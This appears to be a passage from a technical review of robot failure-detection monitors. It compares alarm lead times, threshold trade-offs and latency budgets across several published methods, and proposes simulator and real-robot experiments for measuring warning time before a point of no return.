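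An alarm that comes after something has gone wrong can still be enough if the robot can recover. In the tests with the ball and drawer, RC-NF raised its alarm after someone had taken the ball out of the gripper, and the arm could still go back for it. An equally fast alarm would come too late to save a glass that the gripper had already dropped.

### Alarms timed against a takeover or a grasp

A human takeover is a more useful reference point than the end of a run, because people usually step in before the failure. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from each takeover to the nearest alarm and from each alarm to the nearest takeover, then averaged the two. Their monitor had the shortest average distance on all four tasks. On threading, the next-best method, PATO, averaged 47.1 steps.

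The measure ignores whether an alarm comes before or after the takeover. If a person takes over at step 100, alarms at steps 70 and 130 both score 30, although only the first gives a warning. An alarm at exactly step 100 would score best. A false alarm far from any takeover also increases the average.

Across the four tasks, the monitor's average distance ranged from 23.5 to 89.1 steps. This is well beyond its 10-step forecast, so much of the distance probably comes from false alarms and missed takeovers rather than long warnings.

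Liu and colleagues don't report how many steps the robots took per second. At an assumed 20 steps per second, the 30.1 steps on threading would be 1.5 seconds, and the forecast would reach half a second ahead. Waiting for enough flagged states before calling a person takes at least four steps, or 0.2 seconds at that rate, which leaves at most 0.3 seconds of the forecast.

Their success rates were higher than ThriftyDAgger's, which is better evidence that the alarms came in time. The alarm must often have reached the person while they could still save the run, although the slow tasks made this easier.

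Zheng and colleagues set ContactGuard to check for failure 15 camera frames, or half a second, before the gripper closes. The check takes about 22 milliseconds. In the live tests the robot then paused, so the alarms for the 82 failed grasps ContactGuard caught came before the gripper closed and left time to stop.

This lead time comes from the choice of when to check. The study's simpler classifiers, which used no forecast, classified at the same moment, so forecasting made the result more accurate but not earlier.

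Checking half a second before the gripper closes may still be too late for some grasps. Zheng and colleagues point out that a poor approach can push the object away before closure. The grasp may then already be impossible to save when the monitor checks, though stopping could still prevent further damage.

### Lower thresholds and earlier alarms

A monitor with a lower threshold can raise its alarm sooner, but it will also interrupt more successful runs. In the mug example, suppose the anomaly score is 2 when the grip starts to loosen and rises by 4 per second. Suppose also that the highest score in a successful run follows a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5.

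| Threshold | Alarm | Lead time to the point of no return | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 12.7 s | none | 5% |
| 4.4 | 12.6 s | 0.1 s | 21% |
| 4.0 | 12.5 s | 0.2 s | 50% |

An alarm 0.2 seconds before failure would mean interrupting half of all successful runs. The trade-off would be much better if the score rose earlier or varied less among successful runs.

Lowering the threshold gives an earlier alarm only if the score rises gradually. If the score stays at 2 until the mug slips and then jumps to 10, thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 all give an alarm at 13.0 seconds. A lower threshold then adds false alarms without adding lead time. The jumps that Xu and colleagues illustrate look more like this case.

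Römer and colleagues measured the same trade-off for FIPER's two signals, unfamiliar observations and scattered plans. The table adds alarm times to the previous section's comparison of alarm rules.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Average alarm time (share of the limit) | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Conformal band | 47% | 16% |
| Both signals | Constant conformal | 45% | 13% |
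| Both signals | Separate for each step | 30% | 35% |
| Either signal | Constant conformal | 20% | 57% |
| Either signal | Conformal band | 8% | 82% |
| Either signal | Separate for each step | 2% | 95% |

When an alarm required both signals, replacing the conformal band with separate thresholds moved the average alarm from 47 to 30 percent of the time limit and more than doubled the false alarms. The version with alarms at 2 percent flagged nearly every run almost immediately, so its early alarms don't show that it predicted failures. Römer and colleagues bracket such alarm times if the monitor caught fewer than 40 percent of failures or passed fewer than 40 percent of successful runs.

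Each row's average alarm time also covers a different set of failures. The strictest version caught 59 percent of all failures and the most sensitive caught every one, so the differences in alarm time may be partly due to which failures were included.

Designers face a similar choice when they decide how much evidence to collect before an alarm. In two studies, using a short history of observations added little delay. Römer and colleagues found that using only the current step made alarms just slightly earlier than adding up recent steps, but it flagged most successful runs. When Huang and colleagues lengthened the surgical monitor's history from one to eight past observations, the average delay rose from 0.63 to 0.84 seconds on the 145 failures that every version caught.

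### A time budget

The time from a change in the scene to a stopped arm includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the computation of the score, and the arm's braking. The table below adds these up. The braking time of 200 milliseconds is an assumption, since it depends on the arm's speed and load. For logpZO, another assumption is that the monitor checks only when the policy makes a new plan, every half second.

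| Monitor | Longest wait for a check | Computing the score | Stopping the arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactGuard | 33 | 22 | 200 | 255 |
| RC-NF | 87 | 87 | 200 | 374 |
| logpZO | 500 | 40 | 200 | 740 |
| STAC | 1,450 | 1,450 | 200 | 3,100 |

RC-NF and STAC take longer to compute a score than a camera takes to deliver a frame, so a new observation may have to wait until the previous check finishes. The computing times were measured on different graphics cards, so small differences between them mean little.

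ContactGuard's total is 245 milliseconds shorter than its half-second window. Most of logpZO's total is time spent waiting. Its score takes only 40 milliseconds to compute and doesn't require the policy's plan, so checking as often as the computer allows would reduce the total to about 280 milliseconds.

The totals assume that the score crosses its threshold on the first abnormal observation. In the mug example, the monitor has 700 milliseconds between the first loosening and the point of no return. That point already allows for the time the gripper needs to tighten. RC-NF's waiting and computing would take 174 milliseconds, leaving 526 for the score to rise. With checks every half second, logpZO would leave 160.

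Alerting a person takes far longer. If the person needs two seconds to notice the alarm, understand the scene and take over, ContactGuard's total becomes 2,055 milliseconds, and the person gains control about a second and a half after the gripper would have closed. The robot therefore has to stop by itself before asking for help.

### Measuring lead time to the point of no return

None of the seven studies in the table at the start of this section locates the point of no return in its test runs. It can be located in a simulator, which can save the complete state of the scene at every step and restart from any saved state.

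The experimenters would first let the policy run until it had failed many times on its own. Deliberate faults such as a sudden loss of friction would be less useful, since they may give no warning. For each failed run, they would return to earlier and earlier states and attempt a rescue from each, using a planner, a fallback policy or a person with a remote control. The latest state from which the rescue usually works is an estimate of the point of no return.

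If the chance of rescue only falls as the run goes on, the search can halve the remaining interval with each restart point. A run of 300 steps then needs about nine restart points. Making 20 attempts at each, to allow for chance, takes about 180 simulated rescue attempts per failure. The estimate depends on the rescuer, because a better one might succeed from a later state. The safety value functions described earlier estimate the same boundary without restarts, but their errors would affect the measurement.

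The experimenters should also restart the original policy from the saved states, without any rescue, to find the moment after which it nearly always fails. Römer and colleagues similarly define FIPER's task as flagging situations from which the policy would not succeed if it continued. Suppose that from 12.3 seconds on, the policy is bound to drop the mug, but a rescuer can still save it until 12.7. An alarm between those times is necessary and useful. An earlier alarm could interrupt a run that would have succeeded.

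Each monitor would then process the recorded runs at their original speed, with its real computing delays and a threshold that gives all monitors the same false-alarm rate. The test should report the share of all failures, including missed ones, in which the alarm came at least a given time before the point of no return. If a monitor gives at least 0.3 seconds of lead time in 60 of 100 failures, a response that takes 0.3 seconds can prevent at most 60 of them. An average over caught failures would hide the other 40. The comparison should also include a simple timer, since one would have beaten STAC on Square.

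On a real robot, experimenters can't restore the scene to the moment before a mug slipped. They could instead delay the response to each alarm by a random amount, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 second, and record how often the rescue works. If it works in 90 percent of cases after 0.25 seconds but only 40 percent after 0.5 seconds, many of the alarms left between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds to start a rescue. Some alarms should get no response, to show which runs would have succeeded anyway. Zheng and colleagues did something similar when they let the robot continue after its five-second pause. The test should use objects that can be dropped safely.
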